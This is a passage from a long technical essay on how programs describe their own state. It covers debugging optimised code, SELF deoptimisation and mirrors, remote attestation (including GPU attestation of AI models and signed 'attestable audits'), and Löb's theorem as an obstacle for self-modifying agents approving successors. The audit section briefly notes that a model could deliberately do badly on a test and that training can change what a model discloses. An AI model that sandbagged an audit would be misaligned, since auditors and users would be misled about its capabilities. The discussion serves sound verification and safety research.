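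Stinnett and Kell found more differences for Git with the 2024 versions of Clang and GCC than with the 2021 versions, which suggests that compilers are gaining optimisations faster than the debug information can account for them. They also describe a 2025 study that found that many optimisation steps in LLVM introduce spurious source lines.

### Which program should the debugger describe?

A debugger can disagree with the source code and still be correct. In an example from Di Luna and colleagues, the source program never reaches a certain line, but Clang moves that line's code to a place where the machine runs it early, before it is clear whether the program needs the result. If the debugger stops there, it correctly describes what the machine is doing, but the programmer sees the program reach a line that it should never reach.

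Polle Zellweger named the two options in 1984. A *truthful* debugger shows the optimised program's actual states, translated into source terms as well as possible. An *expected* debugger behaves exactly as it would if the compiler had not optimised the program. After two passes of the loop, a truthful debugger has to report that no value exists for y, while an expected debugger has to report 38.

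Stinnett and Kell argue that a debugger can always give the expected answer in principle. In the extreme case, the debug information could contain the whole unoptimised program, and the debugger could run it on the same input to see what y would be. But its reports would then describe this copy, so they would be accurate about the source program without being grounded in the program that is running. If a compiler bug made the optimised program calculate a wrong result, the copy would still get the right one, and the programmer would see no sign of the bug. Stinnett and Kell accept this drawback and say that users should still be able to choose a view of the real execution.

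### Deoptimisation in SELF

*Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar, 1992) describes a system for SELF, an object-oriented language, that converts part of a program back to unoptimised form in the middle of a run. The debugger can then give expected answers about the program that is actually running.

Suppose the compiler has inlined a procedure g into its caller, f. The machine then has one stack frame where the source code implies two. If the user interrupts the program while g's code is running, the system does roughly the following.

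1. It lets the program continue to the next *interrupt point*, one of the places for which the compiler has recorded how to recover the source-level state.
2. It uses the compiler's record to work out that f and g are both in progress, and finds the value of each of their variables.
3. It compiles unoptimised versions of f and g.
4. It replaces the single frame with two frames, one for f and one for g, and fills in the values.
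5. It continues the run in the unoptimised code.

Only the calls that the user is debugging change form, and the rest of the program keeps running at full speed. The user can also edit a procedure while the program runs and see the effect immediately.

After step 4, Smith's argument applies again at the source level, because the machine runs f and g using the same frames that describe them. The description still depends on the compiler's record. An error in DWARF affects only what the debugger shows, but if this record gave a wrong value for a variable, the program itself would continue with that value, and ordinary tests could reveal the fault.

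This approach limits optimisation. The compiler can rearrange code freely between interrupt points, but it must be able to recover every variable at each one. SELF has an interrupt point at the end of each pass through a loop, so its compiler couldn't have replaced the loop in `example` with a multiplication. It could have avoided storing y by recording that y equals the number of passes so far times 3n + 4, but it would still have had to run every pass.

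Replacing a running procedure's code and frame is now called *on-stack replacement*. Yee traces how the technique began as a debugging aid and later became mainly a tool for optimisation. D'Elia and Demetrescu (2018), in *On-Stack Replacement*, applied it to debugging again. They developed a version they could prove correct, built it in LLVM, and showed that it could repair wrong variable values at breakpoints.

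C++ recently gained a simpler system of this kind. LLVM's *Dynamic Debugging*, which follows an earlier feature from Microsoft, compiles every function twice in advance, once with optimisation and once without. According to the *RFC* (request for comments) that proposed it, the debugger redirects a function to its unoptimised version when the user sets a breakpoint in it. The redirection happens at the function's entry, so unlike SELF's system, it can't help with a call already in progress. It also can't help with examining the memory of a program that has crashed.

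### Mirrors

SELF also introduced *mirrors*, objects whose only purpose is to describe other objects. In many object-oriented languages, a program queries an object directly about its structure, but a SELF program gets a mirror on the object and queries that instead. Gilad Bracha and David Ungar turned this practice into three design principles in 2004.

*Encapsulation* means that a mirror hides how it gets its information, so a debugger can use the same commands for a program on the same machine, a program on another machine, or a stored file. *Stratification* separates mirrors from a program's ordinary operations, so a system that doesn't need mirrors can leave them out. *Ontological correspondence* requires that what mirrors describe match what is in the language. A mirror on a running program should therefore show the procedure g as a call in progress, even if the compiler has inlined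 g and the machine has no frame for it.

Mirrors keep the description separate from the program, a separation 3-Lisp was designed to avoid. The principles specify what a good description looks like and who can obtain one, but they don't make the description true. In SELF, the mirror on g can be correct because deoptimisation can recover g's state.

### Collapsing a tower of interpreters

Reflective towers face the same trade-off between speed and a description that matches the running program. Each level of interpretation that actually runs slows the program, so an efficient system has to compile the levels away. *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (Nada Amin and Tiark Rompf, 2018) shows how to turn a stack of interpreters into a one-pass compiler.

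Their method uses interpreters that can either run a program or generate code for it. Given the expression `(* x x)`, an interpreter works out that this is a multiplication, looks up x twice, and multiplies. If x is 4, it returns 16. If x is a placeholder for a value that will arrive later, the interpreter can do everything except the multiplication, so it returns an instruction to multiply x by x. The interpreter has already recognised the expression, so the generated code doesn't have to.

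Each interpreter in a stack spends most of its time recognising the expressions of the one above it. This work depends only on program texts, which are available in advance, so the system can do it while generating code. For `(* x x)`, the result is a single multiplication, however many interpreters were in the stack.

The method also works when someone has changed one of the interpreters. Suppose a programmer makes an interpreter add one to a counter whenever it looks up a variable. The compiled version of `(* x x)` then contains two instructions that increase the counter, followed by the multiplication. The interpreter is gone, but the program still behaves as it would have under the modified interpreter.

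Amin and Rompf built a reflective language called Purple on this basis, modelled on Brown and Blond. A Purple program can change its interpreter's rules while it runs, but code compiled before the change still follows the old rules. If the programmer now makes the interpreter count multiplications too, the existing code for `(* x x)` will still count only lookups, so the new rules will not describe it correctly. Purple therefore allows programs to be recompiled under the new rules, so that the code matches the description again.

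Recompiling does not restore the state that collapsing removes. The compiled code for `(* x x)` may keep x in a register and have no environment that pairs the name x with a value. To read its environment at that point, a program needs either a level the system has left uncollapsed or a record of how to rebuild the environment from the registers. Such a record is debug information, which someone has to keep correct.

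## Machines that prove their state to another machine

A programmer using a debugger usually controls the machine and can check a doubtful answer in other ways, but a hospital that rents a server in someone else's data centre can't. Before sending patient records, the hospital wants to know which software the server has loaded, but it has only the messages that arrive over the network. A message such as "running approved version 5" may come from a routine that checked the loaded software, or it may be a fixed string in a program written to steal the records.

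The server's owner could publish the source code, but the hospital would still not know whether the server runs it. The hospital might not find out even by visiting the data centre, because an inspection that uses tools built by other people inherits any faults in those tools, as Thompson pointed out in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

*Remote attestation* is a procedure in which one machine gives another evidence about its own state. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) describe its usual structure in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Normally, a separate part of the machine examines the software and produces the evidence, so the software makes no claims about itself. Designers must make sure that the software can't feed that part false information. Attestation relies on this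 separation, whereas 3-Lisp's reports were reliable because the same structure ran the program and described it.

### Measuring each piece before it runs

A *hash* is a short number that a computer calculates from the bytes of a file. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. When a machine calculates the hash of a piece of software for attestation, engineers say that it *measures* the software.

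The machine needs somewhere to record the measurements that later software can't overwrite. Many computers have a separate chip for this, called a Trusted Platform Module. No program can write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only *extend* a register, which means that the chip combines the old value with a new measurement:

```
new value = hash(old value, measurement)
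```

These registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. In a *measured boot*, each piece of software measures the next one before starting it:

1. Code in the machine's read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), extends the register with the result, and starts the bootloader.
2. The bootloader measures the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, extends the register, and starts the kernel.
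3. The kernel measures the application, extends the register, and starts the application.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses two-digit ones. The register starts at 0, and each extension multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The approved bootloader, kernel and application have the hashes 41, 17 and 62. On a second server, someone has changed the kernel, and its hash is now 58.

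| Piece of software | Register on the approved server | Register on the server with the changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 7 × 0 + 41 = 41, so 41 | 7 × 0 + 41 = 41, so 41 |
| Kernel | 7 × 41 + 17 = 304, so 04 | 7 × 41 + 58 = 345, so 45 |
| Application | 7 × 4 + 62 = 90, so 90 | 7 × 45 + 62 = 377, so 77 |

The application is the same on both servers, but the final values differ. The final value also depends on the order of measurement. If the machine measured the application before the kernel, the register would end at 60.

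The changed kernel is already running when it measures the application, so it could record a false measurement. But by then the bootloader has recorded 58, and the kernel can't remove it. With the toy rule, the kernel could still hide the change by recording 75 for the application, because 7 × 45 + 75 = 390, which also leaves 90. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

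The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A listener who receives the value 77 can use the log to find which piece changed. The log needs no protection of its own, because anyone can recalculate the final value from it. If someone edits the log to list 41, 17 and 62, the calculation gives 90, which doesn't match 77.

### Signing a fresh report

The hospital can't read the register directly, so the chip has to sign its value.

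1. The hospital's computer sends the server a random number, called a *nonce*.
2. The chip signs the nonce and the register value together, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server returns the signed report, the log, and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The hospital's computer checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and then looks for the register value on a list of approved values.

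Without the nonce, the server's owner could save a report with the value 90, change the kernel, and keep sending the saved report, as with the stale copy in the counter example. A matching nonce rules this out, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that it shows only that the signature is recent. If the server started three weeks ago, the value the chip signs today still describes what the server loaded then.

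Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the server, from trust, a choice the hospital makes. Two hospitals may receive the same report and decide differently because their lists differ.

### What the signed report establishes

If the checks succeed and the chip and the read-only code work properly, the hospital knows which bytes the server loaded and in what order.

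Attestation shows which bytes the server loaded, but not what those bytes do. Suppose the application contains the altered reading from the counter example, which fetches 8 and prints 7. The server loads the same bytes every time, so the register always ends at the expected value, and the application always prints the wrong number. To learn what a program does, someone has to study or test it, and by Rice's theorem no method can answer such questions for every program. If the hospital's engineers have read the application's source code and compiled it themselves to the hash 62, the report lets them apply their conclusions to a server they have never seen.

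A hash also doesn't show how two programs differ. A kernel with an urgent security fix and a kernel with a back door both produce a value that isn't on the list. Someone therefore has to update the list with every release. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current this list is, along with the design of the protected hardware and the trustworthiness of its vendor.

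The register also doesn't show what has happened since loading. If an intruder exploits a bug in the approved kernel, the server may behave differently while the register stays at 90. The hospital can ask for reports more often, and the kernel can measure more files as it opens them, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the state may always change just after the machine produces a report.

Finally, the report can't show that the hardware is intact. The chip signs what other components send it, starting with the read-only code, and doesn't examine any software itself. Nothing measures the read-only code, because it runs first. Birkholz and colleagues use the term *roots of trust* for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In Smith's terms, they are absorbed, meaning that every report depends on them without describing them. If a root is faulty, the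 hospital could receive a correctly signed 90 from a server in any state.

### Attestation by software alone

On devices that have no such chip, a listener could ask a program to hash the device's memory together with a nonce. However, a modified program could keep a copy of the original software and hash the copy.

Software-only schemes try to detect this by timing the reply. The checking routine is written so that any program that substitutes a copy needs extra steps. Suppose the honest calculation takes 1 second and the dishonest one takes 1.2. The listener can tell them apart only under several assumptions:

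- The listener knows exactly which processor the device has and how fast it runs.
- Nobody can write a faster version of the checking routine.
- The device gets no help from another computer.
- Delays on the connection vary by much less than 0.2 seconds.

These assumptions may hold for a small device on the listener's own desk, but they are hard to defend for a rented server, whose owner could pass the question to a faster machine without the listener noticing.

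One way to reduce the delay is to put the verifier next to the device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) mentions SAGE, a system that checks a graphics processor (GPU) that has no attestation hardware. SAGE's verifier runs in a protected part of the neighbouring Intel processor and establishes a root of trust on the GPU without changing the GPU's hardware. The listener still has to trust the Intel processor.

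### Attesting the chips that run AI models

Companies now use attestation mainly for *confidential computing*, in which a processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. Attestation shows a customer which software started in that protected part. Large language models run mostly on GPUs, and Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100.

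Gu and colleagues worked out how an H100 GPU proves its state to a verifier. The factory burns a unique secret into each chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) to produce a signing key. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates ending with Nvidia's own. It uses a local copy of Nvidia's certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then requests a signed report of 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads the approved values from Nvidia and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

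The listener therefore relies on Nvidia for the secret, the certificates, the approved values and the service that lists cancelled certificates. Outsiders can check little of this, because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer its design from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. Even then, they couldn't establish for certain which of two small processors inside the GPU produces the report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. Both are inside the protected area, so the answer doesn't affect security.

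According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a GPU's report shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia Hopper GPU in confidential mode, while a separate report from the main processor contains the boot measurements. The GPU's report doesn't identify the AI model. A model's weights often arrive after the boot, so to cover them, the measured software has to hash them as they arrive and add the result to a signed report.

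Speed is no longer a strong objection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 chips with the protection on and off. Protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when they answered requests and by 10–13% during training, although poor configurations led to slowdowns of 30–40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protection was secure.

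*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists several companies that already sell protected access to AI models, including NEAR AI Cloud and Tinfoil. It also lists a preview version from Microsoft's Azure. Attestation can also protect the model's owner, who is then the listener. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a proposal from the company OPAQUE that would let owners release a model's weights only to approved hardware. The proposal's public demonstration uses made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips.

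The roots of trust have had faults. Gu and colleagues cite a series of published flaws in the protections of AMD's and Intel's processors, which the makers have to repair with firmware updates. The GPU depends on the main processor, so a flaw in the processor can undermine both. Nvidia's guarantee also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. Accepting a report therefore means assuming that the firmware is up to date and that nobody with the skill and equipment for such an attack has had physical access to the machine.

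### A true report about a different machine

A report can pass every check and still mislead the listener if it describes a different machine from the one that receives the data. When a browser connects to a bank, a protocol called TLS encrypts the traffic and uses a certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols that send attestation evidence in place of this certificate. The evidence shows that a server runs the approved software but not whose server it is, and an attacker may be able to divert the connection to another server.

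SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and that none prevented diversion. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta built for WhatsApp. In a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar adds that attesting while the connection is being set up may never be enough, and proposes attesting again afterwards.

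*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another approach, TLSLatch, which checks the server's identity in the usual way and separately attests that the key for the current connection came from inside the protected environment. The hospital would then have evidence about the owner, the software and the connection, and evidence that all three belong together.

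### Attesting a test as well as a program

A hash identifies a model's weights, but few people can predict from the weights how the model will answer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Attestable Audits* by running a test inside the protected environment. The model's owner and an auditor each load their encrypted material, so neither has to show it to the other. The measured software runs the test and signs a statement containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Later, when a user sends a prompt, the environment checks that it has loaded the same model and signs the prompt, the answer and the score together.

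Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. The model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general-knowledge test and gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts from another test. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed version on an unprotected GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that a version on protected GPUs would be far cheaper.

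The signature guarantees that this model got this score on this test. It doesn't show how the model would score on other prompts, and it would be equally valid for a model that deliberately did badly on the test. It gives no reason to believe what the model outputs about itself, since training can change what a model discloses. But if a model with a good score gives a harmful answer, the signed record preserves evidence that the user can take to a regulator to show that the audit missed something.

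## Agents that must prove their own reasoning sound

An agent that can replace its own program may have to rely on reasoning that nobody has done yet. Suppose a program controls the valve on a steam boiler and could hand the job to a faster version of itself. The faster version would find valve settings that the current one has never considered, so the current one can't check them in advance and can only assess how its successor reasons. If both versions reason in the same way, the agent is judging itself and needs a good reason to believe its own output.

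Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem in a 2013 draft. Its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. This pattern is called *tiling* because it repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design doesn't tile because of a theorem about what a proof system can prove about itself.

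### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in the straightforward design has a *proof system* S, a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving sentences from them. We assume that S includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A computer can store any text as a number, so sentences about numbers can also describe programs and proofs, including proofs in S.

Let `safe(b)` be the sentence "at valve setting b, the pressure stays below the limit". The agent follows this rule:

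```
for each valve setting b, until time runs out:
    if S proves safe(b), choose b and stop
if there is no proof, shut off the fuel
```

The successor follows the same rule with the same S, but it runs on a faster computer and so finds more proofs. Handing over the boiler is itself an action, so the current agent needs a proof that the handover is safe.

Write `□φ` for the sentence "S proves φ". The *soundness schema* for S makes one claim for every sentence φ:

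```
□φ → φ        (if S proves φ, then φ is true)
```

S is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is both, but the agent can act only on what S proves.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked what could be said about sentences that assert their own provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts how Martin Löb answered him with a theorem that applies to every sentence p:

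```
if S proves  □p → p,  then S proves  p
```

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a famous conjecture that is false, although nobody knows it. If S could prove the seemingly harmless premise that the conjecture is true if it is provable, S would also prove the false conjecture.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then p". ψ refers to itself the way a quine does. Critch fills the blank in a formula with that formula's own code number, as `fill(t, t)` did for programs. S can then derive the following lines.

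```
 1.  ψ → (□ψ → p)         by the choice of ψ
 2.  □ψ → □(□ψ → p)       S can prove line 1 and combine proofs
 3.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □p)      S can combine proofs
 4.  □ψ → □□ψ             S can check any proof it has
 5.  □ψ → □p              from 3 and 4
 6.  □p → p               the premise
 7.  □ψ → p               from 5 and 6
 8.  ψ                    from 7, by the choice of ψ
 9.  □ψ                   S can check the proof of line 8
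10.  p                    from 7 and 9
```

The notes on the right rely on three facts about S, which hold for any system strong enough to describe its own proofs. First, if S proves a sentence, S can prove that it does. Second, S can prove that a proof of "if a, then b" and a proof of a together give a proof of b. Third, S can prove, for every sentence a, that if S proves a, then S proves that it proves a.

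Let p be 0 = 1. If S proved `□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1`, it would prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove every instance of its own soundness schema. It can prove `□p → p` only when it can already prove p, and in those cases the agent doesn't need `□p → p`.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that Löb's theorem also holds if □ means "the agent knows that" instead of "it is provable that", as long as the agent's knowledge obeys the same rules. Replacing proof with knowledge therefore doesn't by itself avoid the theorem.

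### Why the agent cannot approve its own copy

To approve the successor, the current agent would need the following argument for every setting b.

```
1.  If the successor chooses b, then S proves safe(b).    from the successor's code
2.  If S proves safe(b), then safe(b).                    the soundness schema
3.  If the successor chooses b, then safe(b).             from 1 and 2
```

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's program. Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem S proves it only for settings that S already proves safe, but the agent needs it for every setting.

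Suppose S proves that setting 10 would burst the boiler. The successor would choose setting 10 only if S also proved that setting 10 was safe, and S would then be inconsistent. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove in S that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also follows from Löb's, a consistent S can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't prove that its successor won't choose a setting the agent knows to be disastrous.

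This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Moser and colleagues list it as related to their own limit on automated reviewers. Their reviewer goes wrong on a change that someone has built specially to defeat it, but this agent can't approve an exact copy of itself, or even prove that it will act safely if it keeps running until tomorrow. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly argues that a machine that rewrites its source code can't affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

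An engineer outside the system can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger theory. The usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, so someone who accepts set theory has a good reason to rely on an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic. But an agent that reasoned in set theory could not prove set theory sound.

### Proving what a register held

The theorem doesn't prevent the agent from reporting its own state. Suppose a program starts with 0 in register r and adds 1 at each step, so that r holds 7 after 7 steps. S can prove this by writing out the eight successive states and checking that each follows from the one before. The same method works for any finite computation whose program and inputs the agent has on record. Critch relies on the underlying general fact that, for any computable function and any input, Peano arithmetic proves which value the function gives.

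S can also prove that register r did not hold 9. A consistent S can prove only some of the following sentences about r.

| Sentence | Can S prove it? |
|---|---|
| After 7 steps, r held 7 | Yes, by writing out the steps |
| After 7 steps, r did not hold 9 | Yes, in the same way |
| This text is a proof in S that r held 7 | Yes, by checking the text |
| If S proves that r held 9, then r held 9 | No, by Löb's theorem |

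To prove even the last row, which sounds like the weakest claim in the table, S would again have to prove its own consistency. S knows that r did not hold 9, so proving the claim means proving that it never makes this particular mistake, and that amounts to proving consistency. S therefore can't endorse its future reports about the register, even though it can report everything the register held.

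Self-endorsement also fails only for claims that S has not yet proved. Once S has proved that r held 7, it can prove "if S proves that r held 7, then r held 7", because it has already proved the second half. The agent can therefore prove each of its true reports about finite computations, one at a time, without ever proving that all its proofs will be correct.

These proofs describe the program as written, not the hardware. If an electrical fault changed r to 8 at the last step, S would still prove that the program leaves 7 in r. A distant listener would need evidence that the machine had followed the program. Attestation provides such evidence, though it can't exclude every fault.

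Proving a report can also take more resources than the work it describes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider a program that searches every text of up to k characters for a proof of some sentence and finds none. The failed search is a finite computation, so S can prove that it failed, but the proof may need more than k characters. A program limited to proofs of k characters could then be unable to prove a true report about its own search. Duclaux and colleagues also warn against confusing a failed search with a refutation, because a sentence with no short proof may still be true.

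### A proof that makes itself true

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. If a system can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable in that system, then the system can prove the sentence. A programmer can arrange for this condition to hold.

Critch's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

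| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for them | 0 for you, 3 for them |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for them | 1 for you, 1 for them |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players normally end up with 1 each. Now let the players be programs that can read each other's source code. A simple program could cooperate only with opponents whose text is identical to its own, but a single added comment would make it defect against what is otherwise a copy of itself. Critch's FairBot looks for a proof instead:

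```
FairBot(k), facing an opponent:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof in S that
        the opponent cooperates with FairBot(k)
    if the search succeeds, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

If S is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will. The outcome is harder to predict when two copies of FairBot meet. Each seems to wait for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all gave either a wrong answer or an invalid argument at first.

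In fact, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". Anyone who reads the code can see that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, which makes p(k) true. S can prove this too. Write `□_n φ` for "S has a proof of φ with at most n characters". Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem is then

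```
if S proves    for all k,      □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)
then S proves  for all k > K,  p(k)
```

for some threshold K. Here f(k) is a limit on proof length that has to grow sufficiently fast, roughly faster than the logarithm of k when S can check its own proofs efficiently. FairBot's limit is k itself, which is easily enough. The general proof of p(k) has a fixed length, and adapting it to a particular k only requires writing down the number k. For large k, the result fits within k characters, and both searches find it.

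Critch assumed that the proof system can check its own proofs using proofs of modest length. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for one specific system, S. If a sentence has a proof of n characters, S can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16, which is enough for the argument. They wrote the whole development in the proof checker Lean, and this step took about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines.

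The sentence p(k) is an accurate self-report, and a listener who knows that S is sound has good reason to rely on it. It is unusual because finding the proof makes FairBot cooperate, so the proof doesn't record a decision FairBot had already made. Similarly, a program with a two-way link changed x to 9 by writing "x is 9" into its self-representation.

Duclaux and colleagues study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. They prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs swaps the outcome. Two copies of CupodBot with a large k therefore both defect, each because it has proved that the other will. CupodBot and its counterpart with the actions swapped each prove a true sentence about themselves, but neither sentence would have been provable if the programmer had made the program look for the opposite one.

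People also make mistakes with such arguments. An earlier paper on these programs described DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that DIMCID cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every opponent when k is large. If DIMCID finds a proof of its sentence, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the sentence true whatever the opponent does. Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID can prove the sentence, which is true but contains no information about the opponent.

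### Successors with weaker systems

A designer can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker proof system. Let S0 be Peano arithmetic, let S1 be S0 plus the soundness schema for S0, let S2 be S1 plus the soundness schema for S1, and so on. An agent that uses S3 can approve a successor that uses S2, because S3 contains the line missing from the argument, that if S2 proves `safe(b)`, then `safe(b)` is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because each system includes the soundness schema for a weaker system rather than for itself.

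The S2 agent can approve an S1 agent, and the S1 agent can approve an S0 agent. But the S0 agent can't use this argument to approve any successor. Starting from S1000 would allow only a thousand successors.

Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, S1 can prove that S0 is consistent, but S0 can't. Later agents will therefore reject some actions that earlier ones could have proved safe, whereas a designer wants self-improvement to make later agents at least as capable.

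### An unspecified number of steps

*Parametric polymorphism* allows every successor to keep the same proof system, but with a weaker form of endorsement. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works the same way for any value of some parameter. Here the parameter is a whole number κ (kappa) whose value no axiom fixes.

In a simplified version, the system S(κ) consists of Peano arithmetic and an axiom of this form for every statement φ about a number:

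```
if κ > 0 and S(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)
```

S(κ) therefore has axioms stating that its own proofs can be trusted, but each use of them reduces the number by one. An engineer can show by induction that these axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything S(κ) proves is also true when κ is 5, so a proof of φ(κ) guarantees φ(5). That is what the axiom requires when κ is 6, so the axioms are true for 6 as well, and the same step works for each later value.

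Suppose the boiler agent now chooses an action only if S(κ) proves that the pressure will stay below the limit for the next κ minutes. The successor will take over after one minute and follow the same rule with the same S(κ). The current agent can reason as follows.

- If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
- If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that the boiler is safe for κ minutes, and the axiom guarantees κ − 1 of them. The agent can check the minute before the handover itself, so the boiler is safe for κ minutes in total.

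S(κ) therefore proves that the handover meets the standard, and the successor can approve the next agent in the same way. An engineer who knows that the axioms are sound for every κ can replace κ with any number, such as 1,000, and conclude that the boiler will stay safe for that many minutes.

The agent itself can't draw this conclusion, because S(κ) can't prove that κ is at least 1,000, or even greater than 0. If the successor proves an ordinary mathematical theorem, the current agent can conclude only that the theorem is true if κ is greater than 0. Adding "κ > 0" to the axioms of S(κ) would restore the full soundness schema for ordinary sentences, and the system would then be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

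The method also works only for some goals. It works for "the pressure stays below the limit" because any failure happens after some definite number of minutes. "The water will eventually boil" has no deadline to count down to, and the successor's proof guarantees nothing when κ is 0, so the agent can't use this argument to leave the heating to its successor.

### Was the demand for proof too strong?

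An obvious objection is that the boiler agent requires too much, since people replace software every day without proving any axioms sound. The objection takes several forms.

The agent already demands a separate proof that each proposed change is safe. This rule makes it miss far more than a few safe changes, because it misses every successor that reasons in the same system and acts on proofs the current agent hasn't seen.

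A better proposal is to let the agent accept a successor's conclusions one at a time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement about a particular action from affirming every judgement it might make. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to affirming every judgement. The successor could search for proofs, and the current agent would check each one before acting on it. A self-modifying machine could work the same way if it were not allowed to rewrite its proof checker or proof system. It could improve its search without limit, but it could act no faster than the checker works. These limits are acceptable for many purposes.

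Another approach is to limit the successor to proofs of at most k characters, since no real machine can use infinitely long ones. For any particular sentence φ and number k, S can prove "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ". The obvious method is to check every text of up to that length, but with 50 possible characters and k = 1,000, there are about 10^1699 texts. Shorter proofs may exist in particular cases, but by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, S can't have a single proof that covers every k when φ is false.

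The most serious version of the objection is that an agent doesn't need certainty. Mathematicians rely on Peano arithmetic without proving its consistency from within it, and an agent could do the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and designs a self-improving system that doesn't try to verify itself exactly. This reading of the theorem is slightly too broad, since an agent can fully certify a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but the decision to settle for less than proof doesn't depend on that reading.

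The usual reply, that small doubts add up, holds when the risks are independent. An agent that is 99.9% sure of each successor then has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 successors without a failure (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), which is a good reason to check each new program very carefully for bugs. But the reply is a poor argument about the soundness schema, because doubts about the same axioms aren't independent. If Peano arithmetic is sound, it is sound for all 1,000 successors.

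An agent could therefore reasonably be confident in its own proof system without being able to prove it sound. But an agent that follows the rule "act only on a proof" can't use that confidence, so the designer has to change the rule.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with *expected utility*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They also use a more modest definition of trust, in which one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent tiles if it trusts its own later decisions in this sense. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They set out to prove that some agents that use expected utility tile.

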